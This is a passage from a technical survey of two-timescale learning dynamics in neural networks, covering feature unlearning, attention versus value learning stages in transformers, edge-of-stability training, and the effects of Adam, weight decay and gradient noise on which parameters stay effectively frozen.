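A small example shows what happens next. Let z be the component of the input along the relevant direction, the target be z − (z² − 1), and the activation be z + z² − 1, which gives S = R − 2R² and T = R² + 2R⁴. Starting from ā = 4, R comes within 1% of 0.121 by τ = 0.14, while a changes by about 0.1%. The two variables have then reached the curve a = 2S′(R)/T′(R), where dR/dτ = 0, and they drift slowly along it. After about 200 more time units, a has doubled to 8 and R has fallen to 0.082.

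This loss of alignment is feature unlearning. In the example, R eventually goes to zero and a to infinity, with their product approaching 1. Half the mean squared error starts at 1.5, falls to 1.25 in the fast phase, and then falls slowly towards 1. The unlearning can't be detected from the training loss, which keeps falling because a large a with a small R fits the linear part of the target better. The network never learns the quadratic part, and it ends up in the lazy regime.

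Singular perturbation theory requires a small parameter, and the equations for R and a do not contain one. The paper therefore computes the two eigenvalues of the equations' Jacobian, the matrix of their partial derivatives, along a simulated trajectory and averages the absolute value of each over the training period. It defines ε as the smaller average divided by the larger. It assumes that ε is much smaller than 1 and that the eigenvector of the fast eigenvalue points almost entirely along R. It then treats ε as a free parameter and lets it go to zero.

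In that limit, it proves that unlearning occurs when two conditions hold. First, the activation must either have a lower-order nonlinear term that the target lacks, or have the wrong sign on the first nonlinear term it shares with the target, as in the example. Second, the starting value ā must lead to a part of the curve from which R drifts towards zero. R decays like τ^(−1/4) or more slowly when the activation has the extra lower-order term, and like τ^(−1/3) in the example, where the sign is wrong.

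The theorem does not directly cover the original equations, in which the target, the activation, ā and the training period together determine ε. Simulations of those equations gave decay rates close to the predicted ones, and real networks with 500 and 1,000 neurons behaved similarly over 10,000 steps. The paper also shows that on the curve the ratio of the eigenvalues shrinks like R⁴ as R goes to zero; in the example, it is about 0.0002 when R = 0.121. The ansatz therefore becomes more accurate as unlearning proceeds, but for trajectories on which R stays large, the evidence for it comes from simulations.

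### A fast mean in attention scores

*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova and colleagues, 2026) proves a two-timescale limit for stochastic gradient descent with a single learning rate. In the paper's model, the attention score between two tokens is xᵢᵀUVᵀxⱼ/√d, where xᵢ and xⱼ are Gaussian vectors of dimension d. Training adjusts the matrices U and V. The fast variable is the normalized trace m = Tr(UVᵀ)/√d, which sets the mean score. The slow variables are averages such as Tr(UVᵀM\*ᵀ)/d, which measures the overlap between UVᵀ and the matrix M\* that generated the targets.

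The trace is fast because it sums small changes to the diagonal entries. Adding 1/√d to every diagonal entry of UVᵀ raises m by 1. If the entries of UVᵀ have a typical size of 1/√d, the ratio of this change's norm to that of UVᵀ is only 1/√d, or 1% for d = 10,000. Training tends to move the diagonal entries in the same direction, because the average update to UVᵀ contains a multiple of UUᵀ + VVᵀ, whose diagonal entries all have the same sign. With learning rate η, one step changes m by order η and the slow variables by order η/d. The fast and slow variables are different combinations of the same weights, so freezing a subset of the weights would not reproduce the approximation.

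During the fast phase, m follows gradient flow on the average loss while the slow variables stay frozen. Afterwards, m stays at the minimizer m\* for the current slow variables. The small remaining gradient on m still affects the slow variables, as in Gerbelot and Mourrat's analysis of the quadratic component. It accumulates over the slow phase, which is d times longer than the fast phase, and adds a term to the slow equations that keeps m at m\* as m\* moves.

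The central condition is local strong convexity. The second derivative of the average loss with respect to m must be at least some λ₀ > 0 throughout a region that contains the starting point, and the loss must have a minimizer in that region for each setting of the slow variables. Xu and colleagues assume that the trajectory stays inside this region until a fixed slow time T, while Marion and Berthier prove the corresponding property for their network. The theorem also requires the learning rate to be at most a constant divided by d·log d and the weight decay to exceed a threshold that can depend on T.

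The fast phase creates no overlap with M\*, but it can determine whether the slow phase does. For a single token and squared loss, the overlap starts to grow on the slow timescale if the average slopes of the student's activation and the target's are both nonzero. The student's average slope depends on m, so a shift in m can change it from zero to nonzero. If the relevant gradients vanish for all uninformative settings of U and V, the model learns nothing about M\* within order d²·log d samples. An analysis that averages out the fast phase must record where m settles to distinguish these cases.

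### How these separations end

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, the separation ends because the slow group grows. A dormant neuron affects the residual once its norm reaches order 1, and from then on it moves as fast as the active ones. Reducing the starting norm from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ only doubles the time needed to reach order 1 if κ = 2, but makes it 1,000 times longer if κ = 3.

The pretrained neurons in Boursier and Flammarion's model move about α² times as fast as the new one, so the theorem doesn't cover periods of order 1/α². In this setting the pretrained neurons barely move by then, because the loss and all its gradients go to zero as the new neuron reaches its target. With noisy labels, some gradient could remain, and the pretrained neurons could eventually drift.

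A separation can also end when the fast variable's equilibrium becomes unstable. In the unlearning model, R returns to the curve a = 2S′(R)/T′(R) at a rate proportional to the curve's slope, and this rate falls to zero where the curve turns back. Some simulated trajectories leave the curve at such points, and R then changes quickly until it reaches another stable part, where the slow drift resumes. For attention scores, the convexity condition rules this out up to time T, but the theorem gives no way to predict how large T can be.

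A ratio of speeds measured at the start of training cannot rule out any of this. When the two-weight network starts with u = 0.1 and a = 0, the speed of u is initially zero, but u still grows tenfold.

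## Can attention weights be held fixed while the rest of a transformer learns?

A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens, usually words or pieces of words, with a vector xᵢ for the token at position i. Its attention layers combine information from different positions using three matrices. The query matrix Q and the key matrix K determine how much each position receives from the others. For information passing from position i to position j, the score is (Kxᵢ)·(Qxⱼ)/√d, where d is the dimension of the vectors Kxᵢ and Qxⱼ. The softmax function turns these scores into positive attention weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to 1 over i. The value matrix V determines what information is passed, and position j receives the weighted sum Σᵢ AᵢⱼVxᵢ.

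If Q and K are zero, every attention score is zero and each position takes a plain average over the sequence. The layer's output is then linear in V, so training V is as easy to analyze as training the output layer of a two-layer network. Several papers therefore hold attention fixed while V or the feed-forward layers learn.

### Why the value matrix moves first

Let gⱼ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at position j, and let x̄ⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼxᵢ be the average that position j takes. The chain rule gives

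gradient for V = Σⱼ gⱼx̄ⱼᵀ,

gradient for Q = KC/√d,  gradient for K = QCᵀ/√d,

where C = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(gⱼ·V(xᵢ − x̄ⱼ))xᵢxⱼᵀ. The gradient for Q contains K as a factor, and the gradient for K contains Q. Both also contain V through C, because it makes no difference where a position looks if it gathers nothing. If all three matrices start at a small size δ, the gradients for Q and K are of order δ², while the gradient for V does not shrink with δ. This is another case of speed set by the scale of the weights.

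A layer with one query weight q, one key weight k and one value weight v shows how long the difference lasts. Suppose two tokens carry independent numbers s and n with variance 1, and the target is s. The output is v(ps + (1 − p)n), where p = 1/(1 + exp(−qk)) is the attention on the useful token. Half the expected squared error is ½(vp − 1)² + ½v²(1 − p)². While p is near ½, v approaches 1 at rate ½, and q and k grow at a relative rate of v/4.

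If v starts at 0 and q and k start at 0.01, v reaches 0.99 at t = 9.2. By then q and k have grown sixfold, but p is still 0.501, and it does not pass 0.6 until about t = 19. Starting q and k at 0.0001 would delay this by about 18 time units. Starting them at 0.3 would bring p to 0.6 by about t = 5, before v has settled, so there would be no separate stages.

### Values first, then attention

Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, use this difference to divide training into two stages. In the value stage, Q and K are zero while V trains. In the attention stage, V stays at its optimum from the value stage while the attention weights adapt. Charlie Snell and colleagues had made a similar assumption in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021), for translation models built on an older recurrent architecture. Li and colleagues arrived at theirs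 independently, and describe the earlier version as intuitive but lacking theoretical or empirical validation.

Their theorems concern a one-layer model that fills in hidden words. Each document mixes a few topics, and each word belongs to exactly one topic. When attention is uniform and the penalty on the weights approaches zero, the best V has larger entries for pairs of words from the same topic than for other pairs. With V fixed at this optimum, the best attention weights are larger, on average, between words from the same topic.

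The penalty matters because without it the value stage has many minimizers, which is the failure of uniqueness discussed under Tikhonov's theorem. One minimizer is a V that is diagonal except for the entries for the hidden-word marker, and it leads to a different attention stage. In trained models whose V had topic blocks, the average attention from a word to other words was about 0.010 within the same topic and 0.007 across topics. In models whose V was close to diagonal, attention was lower within the same topic, at about 0.0018, than across topics, at about 0.0026. Predicting the attention stage therefore requires knowing which minimizer the value stage reaches.

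Li and colleagues started all the matrices near zero and trained them together to see whether the stages occur when nothing is frozen. In the one-layer model, V grew during the first 400 steps while Q and K stayed near zero, and then Q and K grew while the norm of V levelled off. A model with four layers and four attention heads per layer, trained on Wikipedia, followed roughly the same pattern in every layer. V grew and changed direction quickly over roughly the first 100 steps, and Q and K grew mainly between steps 100 and 400.

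These curves are better evidence for freezing attention early in training than for freezing V afterwards. Li and colleagues point out that V keeps changing from step to step after its norm levels off, and that it "locally rotates" around the origin. They measure this with the cosine distance c = (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between V and its value ten steps earlier. If the norm is constant, V has moved by 2√c times its norm, so a cosine distance of 0.01 means V has moved by 20% of its norm. They therefore call freezing V a simplification, although V ends up close to the predicted optimum.

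The one-weight layer behaves similarly. Its best v for a given p is p/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is 1 at p = ½, rises to 1.21 and returns to 1 at p = 1. During the attention stage, v climbs to about 1.19, then falls back. Freezing v at 1 gives the right endpoint but misses this rise and fall. Quasi-static elimination, which sets v to its best value for the current p, is also inaccurate, because early in the stage v and the product qk adapt at the same rate, and v covers only half the distance to its moving optimum.

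Li and colleagues also trained V alone, holding Q and K at zero throughout, and the loss was only slightly higher than when they trained all three. Attention can therefore stay frozen on this task with little effect on the loss, but that also makes the task a weak test of what happens when attention has to learn. They add that the stages depend on the initialization and learning rate, and are usually not visible with common default settings.

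### Do the gradient sizes justify freezing the other weights?

Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, examine the later stage more closely in a one-layer transformer with an attention layer and two feed-forward matrices, trained to classify sequences into two classes. The outer weights are V and the feed-forward matrices. If every weight starts at size s, the loss depends on the outer weights through a term of order s³, but on Q and K only through terms of order s⁵. The gradient for V is then of order s², and the gradients for Q and K are of order s⁴, so the outer weights grow first.

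For the next stage, Chen and Luo assume that the outer weights have almost reached a stationary point of the loss under uniform attention, with gradients of order δ², and that Q and K are still of order δ. They derive gradients of order δ² for the outer weights and δ for Q and K in the full loss. Treating the outer weights as fixed then gives, with their row-vector convention,

dQ/dt = FK,  dK/dt = FᵀQ,

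where F depends on the data and the outer weights. These equations are linear, and their solution grows fastest along the largest singular value of F. If that value is unique, Q and K approach rank one relative to their size.

Much of the separation comes from the assumption, which already makes the outer gradients small under uniform attention. Order δ is also only an upper bound on the gradients for Q and K. Suppose that uniform attention already classifies every training example correctly. Then the exponential loss that Chen and Luo use has no minimum at finite weights, so the outer gradients become small only because the loss does. F contains the same losses as factors, so it shrinks too. When the outer gradients are of order δ², those for Q and K are therefore of order δ³, apart from logarithms, and the outer weights change faster than Q and K.

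Freezing the outer weights therefore requires a stationary point where some examples still have a large loss but their contributions to the outer gradients cancel. Then F can be of order 1, and the approximation works well for Q and K. While Q and K have size q, they move the outer weights at a speed of order q². Since q grows exponentially, their total movement is also of order q², which barely changes F until q approaches 1.

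The same argument does not justify freezing the outer weights when predicting the model's output. The attention scores are also of order q², so the movement of the outer weights and the change in attention affect the output by the same order of magnitude. In the one-weight layer, the change in v accounts for a third of the early change in the coefficient vp.

The rank-one result is also limited in time, because its proof lets t go to infinity but the linear equations fail once q is of order 1. If Q and K start at 0.01 with equal components along the top two singular directions of F, and F's second singular value is 80% of its first, the second component is still about 40% as large as the first when q reaches order 1.

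Chen and Luo report that joint training followed the predicted order. In a one-layer model trained on synthetic sequences, the outer weights changed first, the loss reached a long plateau, and then Q and K began to move and their effective rank fell sharply. A two-layer model trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, behaved similarly. Both models started with small weights. In the WikiText model, which had width 64 and no layer normalization, the starting weights had a standard deviation of about 0.007, compared with 0.125 under the common 1/√width rule.

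Their evidence that the outer weights stay fixed is weaker. They compare the singular vectors of each outer matrix at adjacent steps and find similarities very close to 1. But a vector that turns steadily with a similarity of 0.9999 per step would turn 90 degrees in about 110 steps. Comparing the singular vectors at the start and end of the attention stage would be a better test.

### Stages that a proof imposes

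A proof can also avoid comparing how fast the components learn by training them one at a time. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) does this for a transformer with two attention layers. An induction head is an attention mechanism that finds earlier places in a text resembling the current one and uses what followed them to predict the next token. In the paper's data, each token depends on a few earlier tokens, called its parents, according to a rule that changes from sequence to sequence, so the model has to infer the rule from each sequence.

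Their training has three stages:

1. The feed-forward layer learns which set of earlier positions is most informative.
2. Each relevant head in the first attention layer concentrates on one of those positions.
3. A single number in the second attention layer grows, so that the model increasingly copies from places where the history matches.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues train one part of the model in each stage while every other weight stays fixed, and prove that this procedure converges to an induction head that can use several parents. They say they use the stages mainly for analytical convenience, and they report similar convergence in experiments where everything trains at once. Those experiments don't show that the components learn one after another in joint training.

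The proof also requires attention to start out non-uniform, with each head favoring its assigned position. The paper describes this as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads, but the condition is strict. With three heads and a window of three positions, each head must already put at least 98.9% of its attention on its assigned position. The first stage therefore freezes attention close to its final pattern, and the second stage only has to sharpen it.

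*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) instead derives the start of the ordering and then assumes that the ordering is complete. In its sequences, a trigger token is followed with a fixed probability by a generic token that is the same in every sequence, and otherwise by a target that varies between sequences. The model can learn the generic token as a fixed association, but it has to find the target in the context.

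The simplified model has one linear feed-forward layer and one attention layer, with the query and key matrices merged into one and all weights starting at zero. The merged matrix has no gradient at first because the value matrix, V, is zero. After one gradient step, the feed-forward layer favours the generic token by an amount proportional to its learning rate. With N ordinary tokens in the vocabulary, V's contribution is about N times smaller at the same learning rate. The number of examples needed to learn the association reliably grows only logarithmically with N for the feed-forward layer, but is on the order of N for V.

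A second theorem assumes that the feed-forward layer has learned the generic token and that V has acquired a suitable structure. Under these assumptions, one more step with unlimited data makes attention favour positions where the target follows the trigger. The preference for the target over the generic token is at least of order N⁻⁴, which for N = 65 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ before constants and the learning rate. Neither theorem covers the training between the first step and the state assumed in the second theorem, so together they do not prove that the feed-forward layer finishes learning before attention starts.

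The experiments support this order. A two-layer transformer trained jointly learned to predict the generic token within very few steps and learned to find the target later. When its second feed-forward layer was removed after training, the model gave the correct target a probability of about 0.98. Pythia-1B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, mostly predicted "the" between about steps 10 and 1,000 on sentences that called for a name from the context. The right name became the more likely prediction after about 2,000 steps. These observations show when abilities appear, but the attention weights may have been changing well before the predictions improved.

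### Changing which part learns faster

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, vary the speeds directly. They train a single attention layer in which some tokens identify the right answer and the rest carry no information. Let r be the learning rate of the query-key weights divided by that of the output-value weights, which turn the gathered information into a prediction. Under symmetry assumptions on the data, gradient flow reduces to two numbers, the query-key scale μ and the output-value scale ν. Dividing the equation for μ by the one for ν gives

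dμ/dν = r(M − 1)(1 − p)ν/(Mb),

where p is the share of attention on informative tokens, M is the number of classes and b is the number of informative tokens per class. Time has dropped out, so the attention at a given output scale depends on r and not on how long training took. The loss depends on the product pν. A model can therefore reach a low loss by looking at the right tokens or by amplifying what it gathers from nearly uniform attention.

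The table shows solutions to their equations for 5 classes, 50 informative tokens per class, and sequences with 5 informative and 50 uninformative positions. In each case, training stops when the loss reaches 0.01.

| r | Attention on informative tokens | Output-value scale ν |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11% | 54 |
| 1 | 36% | 17 |
| 100 | 96% | 6.2 |

Uniform attention would put 9% on the informative tokens. At r = 0.01, treating attention as frozen is accurate for this whole run, but that is little evidence that it would be accurate for a run with r = 100 that reaches the same loss. Longer training would eventually sharpen attention at any r, but at r = 0.01 the informative tokens would receive 50% of the attention only when the loss was about 10⁻⁴³.

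Vashisht and Ramaswamy found the same contrast on real data. They raised the learning rate of the query-key weights by factors of 20 to 100 and measured how often a large share of attention fell on tokens that people had marked as relevant. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, this happened in 43.0% of cases, up from 12.7%, while the model's F1 score, a measure of answer accuracy, rose only from 56.1 to 56.9. On two other datasets, attention also became much sharper, and accuracy rose by about one percentage point. They caution that sharper attention does not necessarily explain a model's predictions faithfully.

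The way a model represents its weights can have a similar effect even with equal learning rates. Training the output and value matrices separately, instead of as one merged matrix, makes their product grow faster as it gets larger. To isolate this effect, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the share of attention on informative tokens and trained only the output side. With separate matrices, the loss came close to zero at a share of only 0.2, so sharpening attention further could reduce it very little. With a merged matrix, the loss fell more slowly, and sharper attention could still reduce it for longer.

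This limits what one can infer from theories that assume in advance which weights learn faster. According to Vashisht and Ramaswamy, *Scan and Snap*, a 2023 analysis by Yuandong Tian and colleagues, assumes that the output-value weights learn faster. When nearly uniform attention is enough to fit the data, reversing the speeds may leave the final loss unchanged, but the attention pattern derived for one order need not appear under the other.

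## Do the assumptions survive finite steps, gradient noise and Adam?

Most of the theorems so far describe gradient flow. Practitioners take finite steps, usually with the Adam optimizer, using gradients estimated from small random batches of data. All three differences can change which parameters are slow and for how long.

### How far apart finite steps can keep two speeds

On the loss ½Sx², a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If the curvature S exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x flips sign and grows in magnitude at every step. The fast group's learning rate must therefore stay below 2 divided by its largest curvature.

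Strong separation takes many steps because the fast group's largest curvature limits its learning rate. Suppose the fast group's curvatures range from 1 to 1,000. Its learning rate must then be below 0.002, and its slowest direction needs about 500 steps to close 63% of its distance to the minimum. A slow group that adapts 100 times more slowly needs 50,000 steps. The timescale ratio ε = 8 × 10⁻⁴¹ from Marion and Berthier's theorem would require more than 10⁴⁰ steps, because the fast group's learning rate can't be raised to compensate for such a small ε.

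A fast group near the limit also settles slowly. At S = 1/η, one step reaches the minimum, but at S = 1.9/η each step removes only 10% of the error, and at S = 2/η the error never shrinks.

### Training at the stability limit

Networks often train at this limit. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, trained an image classifier by gradient descent on its full training set, with η = 0.01. The sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, rose to 2/η = 200 around step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction and the loss went up. But training did not diverge. The sharpness dropped below 200, the oscillations shrank, and the cycle started again. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

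A Taylor expansion explains the drop. Let w̄ be the average path and x the displacement from it along the sharpest direction, u. The gradient is then approximately

∇L(w̄) + xS·u + ½x²∇S(w̄).

The middle term changes sign with x and averages out. The last term does not, so the oscillation also pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Averaging over the oscillation gives what Cohen and colleagues call the central flow,

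dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is the variance of the oscillation, set to whatever value keeps S from rising above 2/η. In their experiments gradient descent stayed close to this flow, while its distance from gradient flow grew large. Below the limit, ordinary gradient flow was a good approximation.

At the edge, then, quasi-static elimination needs a correction. The sharpest direction is a fast variable that never settles, and replacing it with the bottom of the valley drops the term ½σ²∇S. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, shows why a smaller ε does not help. One of his examples has the loss

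½(y + x)x² − ε(x + y),

where x is the position across a valley and y the position along it. The valley's curvature is y, and the gradient with respect to y is ½x² − ε. If x stayed at the bottom, y would grow forever. With η = 0.3, it actually stops at about 2/η = 6.67, where x oscillates with an average square of 2ε. For ε = 0.0001, that is an oscillation of only about 0.014. The oscillation shrinks like √ε, but its square is of order ε, the same as the force driving y.

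Berthier finds three timescales in such valleys. At ε = 0.0001, x flips at every step, the size of the oscillation fluctuates over roughly 100 steps, and the weights drift along the valley over roughly 10,000 steps. His derivation is formal rather than rigorous, and it assumes that the limiting path stays within the sharpness limit. This assumption can fail in artificial examples.

### What Adam does to a separation

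Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square. It changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + c), where η is the learning rate and c is a tiny constant. Suppose η is 0.001 and two groups of weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.001. Plain gradient descent moves them by 0.001 and 0.000001 per step, but Adam moves both by about 0.001. Lowering the second group's learning rate by a factor of 100 does make Adam move it 100 times more slowly. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) likewise notes that the size of Adam's update to a whole layer depends on the layer's learning rate but not on the scale of its gradient.

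Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, moves each weight at a fixed speed in whichever direction lowers the loss. In the two-weight network f = au, with target 1 and a starting at 0, gradient flow conserves u² − εa², while sign descent conserves u − εa until the network fits its target. The table shows how much u grows from its starting value u₀.

| u₀ | Learning-rate ratio ε | Growth of u, gradient flow | Growth of u, sign descent |
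|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 224% | 62% |

In the first row, u was slow only because its starting value was large, and sign descent removes most of the resulting separation. In the second, the separation comes from the learning rates, and sign descent preserves it to within a factor of two. Normalization can also make freezing more accurate, as in the third row, where u speeds up as a grows under gradient flow but moves exactly ε times as far as a under sign descent.

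The stages of attention learning are more fragile. In the one-weight attention layer of the previous section, gradient flow kept the attention p on the useful token near ½ until v had settled. Under sign descent with equal learning rates and q and k starting at 0.01, p is 0.73 when v reaches 0.99. It is still 0.73 at that point if q and k start at 0.0001. Lowering their learning rate by a factor of 100 restores the separation, and p is then 0.5001 when v reaches 0.99.

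Dormant neurons also start growing early under sign descent. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) derives the time that sign descent needs to grow a product of L equal weights from s to b, which is b^(1/L) − s^(1/L). Take the earlier example of two pairs of weights that start at 0.001 and have targets of 2 and 1 for their products. Gradient flow fits one pair after the other, but under sign descent they grow together, and the smaller target is 90% fitted at t = 0.95 and the larger at t = 1.34. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) likewise finds that, in models of this kind, sign descent escapes saddle points more easily than gradient descent, which needs learning rates that would be unrealistically large for fine-tuning.

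Real gradients are noisy, and Adam divides by a root mean square that includes the noise. A group whose gradient has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 takes an average step of about 0.7η, while a group with mean 0.001 and standard deviation 0.1 takes an average step of about 0.01η. So a timescale separation can survive under Adam when the slow group's gradients are noisier relative to their mean, but small gradients alone do not produce one.

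Adam has its own stability limit. The curvature after Adam's rescaling can be at most 2(1 + β₁)/(η(1 − β₁)) for training to be stable, where β₁ sets how slowly past gradients fade from the running average m. For the usual β₁ = 0.9, this is 38/η. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Fong and Yang, 2026) describes a feedback that keeps training near this limit. When the rescaled curvature exceeds it, the weights overshoot and the gradients grow, which raises v, the running average of squared gradients, and shortens the steps. When the curvature is below the limit, the gradients shrink and the steps lengthen again. The paper proves versions of this for quadratic losses and, without momentum, for more general losses. In its full-batch experiments on networks up to GPT-2 medium, successive gradients also repeatedly pointed in nearly opposite directions.

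A fast group trained with Adam may therefore never settle exactly. Under Fong and Yang's equations, a weight on a one-dimensional quadratic can alternate forever between two points about 0.026η on either side of the minimum when β₁ = 0.9, whatever the curvature. Lowering the fast group's learning rate η reduces this error, but lowering ε does not.

### Weight decay evens out relative speeds

AdamW, the version of Adam common in language-model training, also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, analyse what this does to a neuron with C incoming weights when gradient noise dominates. Each gradient eventually adds about η²C to the squared length of the weight vector, while decay removes a fraction 2ηλ per step. The two balance at a length of √(ηC/(2λ)), and the vector then turns at each step by about

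√(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) radians.

The angle each layer turns per step does not depend on the size of its gradient, so layers with very different gradients turn at the same speed. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, the angle is 0.0032 radians, or 0.19 degrees. Layers take a few multiples of 1/(2ηλ) steps to reach this rate, and 1/(2ηλ) is 5,000 here.

These small turns add up. In the same random-walk model, the expected cosine similarity between a weight vector and its value N steps earlier is about exp(−ηλN), which corresponds to an angle of about 25 degrees after 1,000 steps and 68 degrees after 10,000. In a real network, a consistent gradient can keep part of the direction fixed.

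Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi measured the rotation in a ResNet-50 image classifier trained by gradient descent with momentum, which has a corresponding formula, and in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained with AdamW. In every layer whose output did not depend on the length of its weights, the rotation converged to the predicted value. Standard transformers lack this property, but their rotation was often close to the prediction anyway. When they put the weight penalty into the loss instead, so that Adam rescaled it along with the gradient, rotation speeds in a ResNet-18 differed by a factor of about 30 between layers, equivalent to a factor of about 1,000 in the learning rate. This version was also about half a percentage point less accurate, and forcing the layers to rotate at equal speeds recovered roughly all of the lost accuracy.

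Weight decay can also undo a separation imposed through learning rates. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, point out that the equilibrium size of an update relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ), so cutting one group's learning rate by a factor of 100 cuts its relative updates by only a factor of 10 in the long run. In another version of AdamW, where the weights shrink by a fixed fraction per step independent of η, the difference eventually disappears, because the slow group's weights shrink until its updates are as large relative to the weights as the other group's.

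Suppose two groups of weights have learning rates of 0.001 and 0.00001. Both start with a typical weight size of 0.02, and weight decay shrinks both by a fraction 0.0001 per step. Under the same random-walk model, their updates relative to weight size are within about 11% of each other after 40,000 steps. This matters most for layers followed by normalization, where only the direction of the weights affects the output.

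Kosson, Welborn and colleagues saw this effect in pretraining runs with the LLaMA language-model architecture. The μP rules gave wider networks lower learning rates, but with the fixed-fraction decay, narrow and wide networks had similar relative weight updates and similar relative changes in layer outputs later in training. An explicit learning-rate ratio is therefore reliable under Adam over periods too short for weight decay to change the norms much. Over longer runs, the decay settings also matter.

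### Noise moves weights along the minima

Gradient flow stops when it reaches a minimum. With more parameters than training examples, the minima usually form a connected set, and noisy gradients can keep moving the weights along it. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes the mechanism. Noise pushes the weights off the set and the gradient pulls them back, so after about 1/η steps they fluctuate around it at a distance of order √η. As at the edge of stability, these fluctuations have an average effect, which here pushes the weights along the set, often towards flatter regions. This drift is of order η² per step, so a visible change takes about 1/η² steps. The ratio of the two timescales is therefore of order η. With η = 0.001, directions that look frozen for thousands of steps can move substantially over a million.

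The two-weight network shows this with equal learning rates. Add a random +0.5 or −0.5 to the target at each step, and let r be the resulting error, au minus the noisy target. One step of gradient descent gives exactly

new (u² − a²) = (1 − η²r²)·(u² − a²).

Gradient flow from u = 3 and a = 0 ends at u = 3.02 and stays there. With η = 0.01, the noisy version fits the target, on average, within about 50 steps. Over 1,000 steps u² − a² then falls by only about 2.5%, but after 100,000 steps u has fallen to roughly 1.2 and a has risen to about 0.83, while their product has stayed near 1.

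In larger models, the drift can change the predictions. Li, Wang and Arora study a linear rule in which only k of d coefficients are nonzero, and a model that represents each coefficient as a difference of two squares. If the starting weights are large enough to make training lazy, gradient descent needs on the order of d examples. With label noise and a small enough learning rate η, training leaves the lazy regime and needs only on the order of k·log d. Freezing the derivative because the loss had stopped falling would miss this improvement. The paper's general limit theorem requires a smooth set of minima with the same number of curved directions everywhere, and it applies in the limit where η goes to zero and the number of steps grows like 1/η².

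Whether and how quickly noise causes drift depends on its type. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, prove that noise of variance σ² causes drift after about 1/(ησ²) steps if it comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and after about 1/(η²σ²) steps if it is label noise. With η = σ² = 0.01, that is 10,000 steps for dropout and a million for label noise. Ordinary minibatch noise causes no drift on either timescale when the model fits every example. In the equation for u² − a², the drift stops because r goes to zero without label noise. Language models in pretraining do not fit every token, so their gradient noise does not go to zero.

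Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) prove in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* that the drift also takes place over about 1/η² steps under Adam, though towards different minima. With label noise, stochastic gradient descent lowers the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights, while Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of those curvatures. In experiments, this helped Adam recover sparse linear rules from less data but gave no advantage in deep matrix factorization.

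### When neither approximation applies

Both groups can move at similar speeds after the slow group stops looking frozen and before the fast group has settled. Borkar (2025), in *A dynamic view of some anomalous phenomena in SGD*, links this middle period to the plateaus of grokking and to temporary rises in test error. He models the loss as f(x, εy), because functions of many variables often depend strongly on only a few. All the weights share one learning rate η, but the gradient for y contains a factor ε, so y is the slow group. If each group has a unique minimizer, the long-run mean squared error is of order η + ε.

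In the middle period, the updates to x and y are similar in size. Borkar argues that noise then keeps x at a distance of order √η from its minimizer, and that this disturbs y more than the other sources of error do. He presents this as an explanation rather than a theorem, partly because his bound on the noise holds on average and not for each run.

Both approximations can be accurate even when x and y move at similar speeds. Suppose there is no noise, x's gradient starts at 1 and decays like exp(−t), and y's gradient starts at ε = 0.001. The two speeds match at t = 6.9, when y has moved by only about 0.007 and x is within about 0.001 of its minimizer. Freezing y and eliminating x are both accurate then, as Tikhonov's theorem predicts. Both fail when y can move far before x settles, either because ε is not small or because the two groups adapt at the same rate, as in the attention stage of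 the one-weight layer.

Adam would weaken the separation in Borkar's model but not remove it. To change the second argument of f by 1, y must move 1/ε. Gradient flow moves y at a speed of about ε, so this takes about a million time units when ε = 0.001. Sign descent moves y at speed 1, so it takes 1,000. Under both methods, x needs about one time unit.

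## How can one measure whether parameters have stayed put?

In the small models above, an equation gives the value of every weight. A single matrix in a language model can have millions of entries, so researchers have to summarize its movement. They compare its directions or its size at two points in training, or they freeze the matrix and see whether the result of training changes.

### Comparing directions

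Many freezing claims concern a subspace, such as the span of the top r singular vectors of a gradient. Let U₁ and U₂ be d × r matrices, each with perpendicular unit columns that span one of two such subspaces. The singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the r principal angles θ₁, …, θᵣ between the subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already paired in their own subspace. The angles are all zero if the subspaces coincide and all 90 degrees if they are perpendicular.

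Most measures condense these angles into one number. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, compared the dominant subspace, the span of the k directions in which the loss curves most, at different steps of training. Let P be the projection onto the earlier subspace, and let v₁, …, vₖ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the later one. Their overlap is

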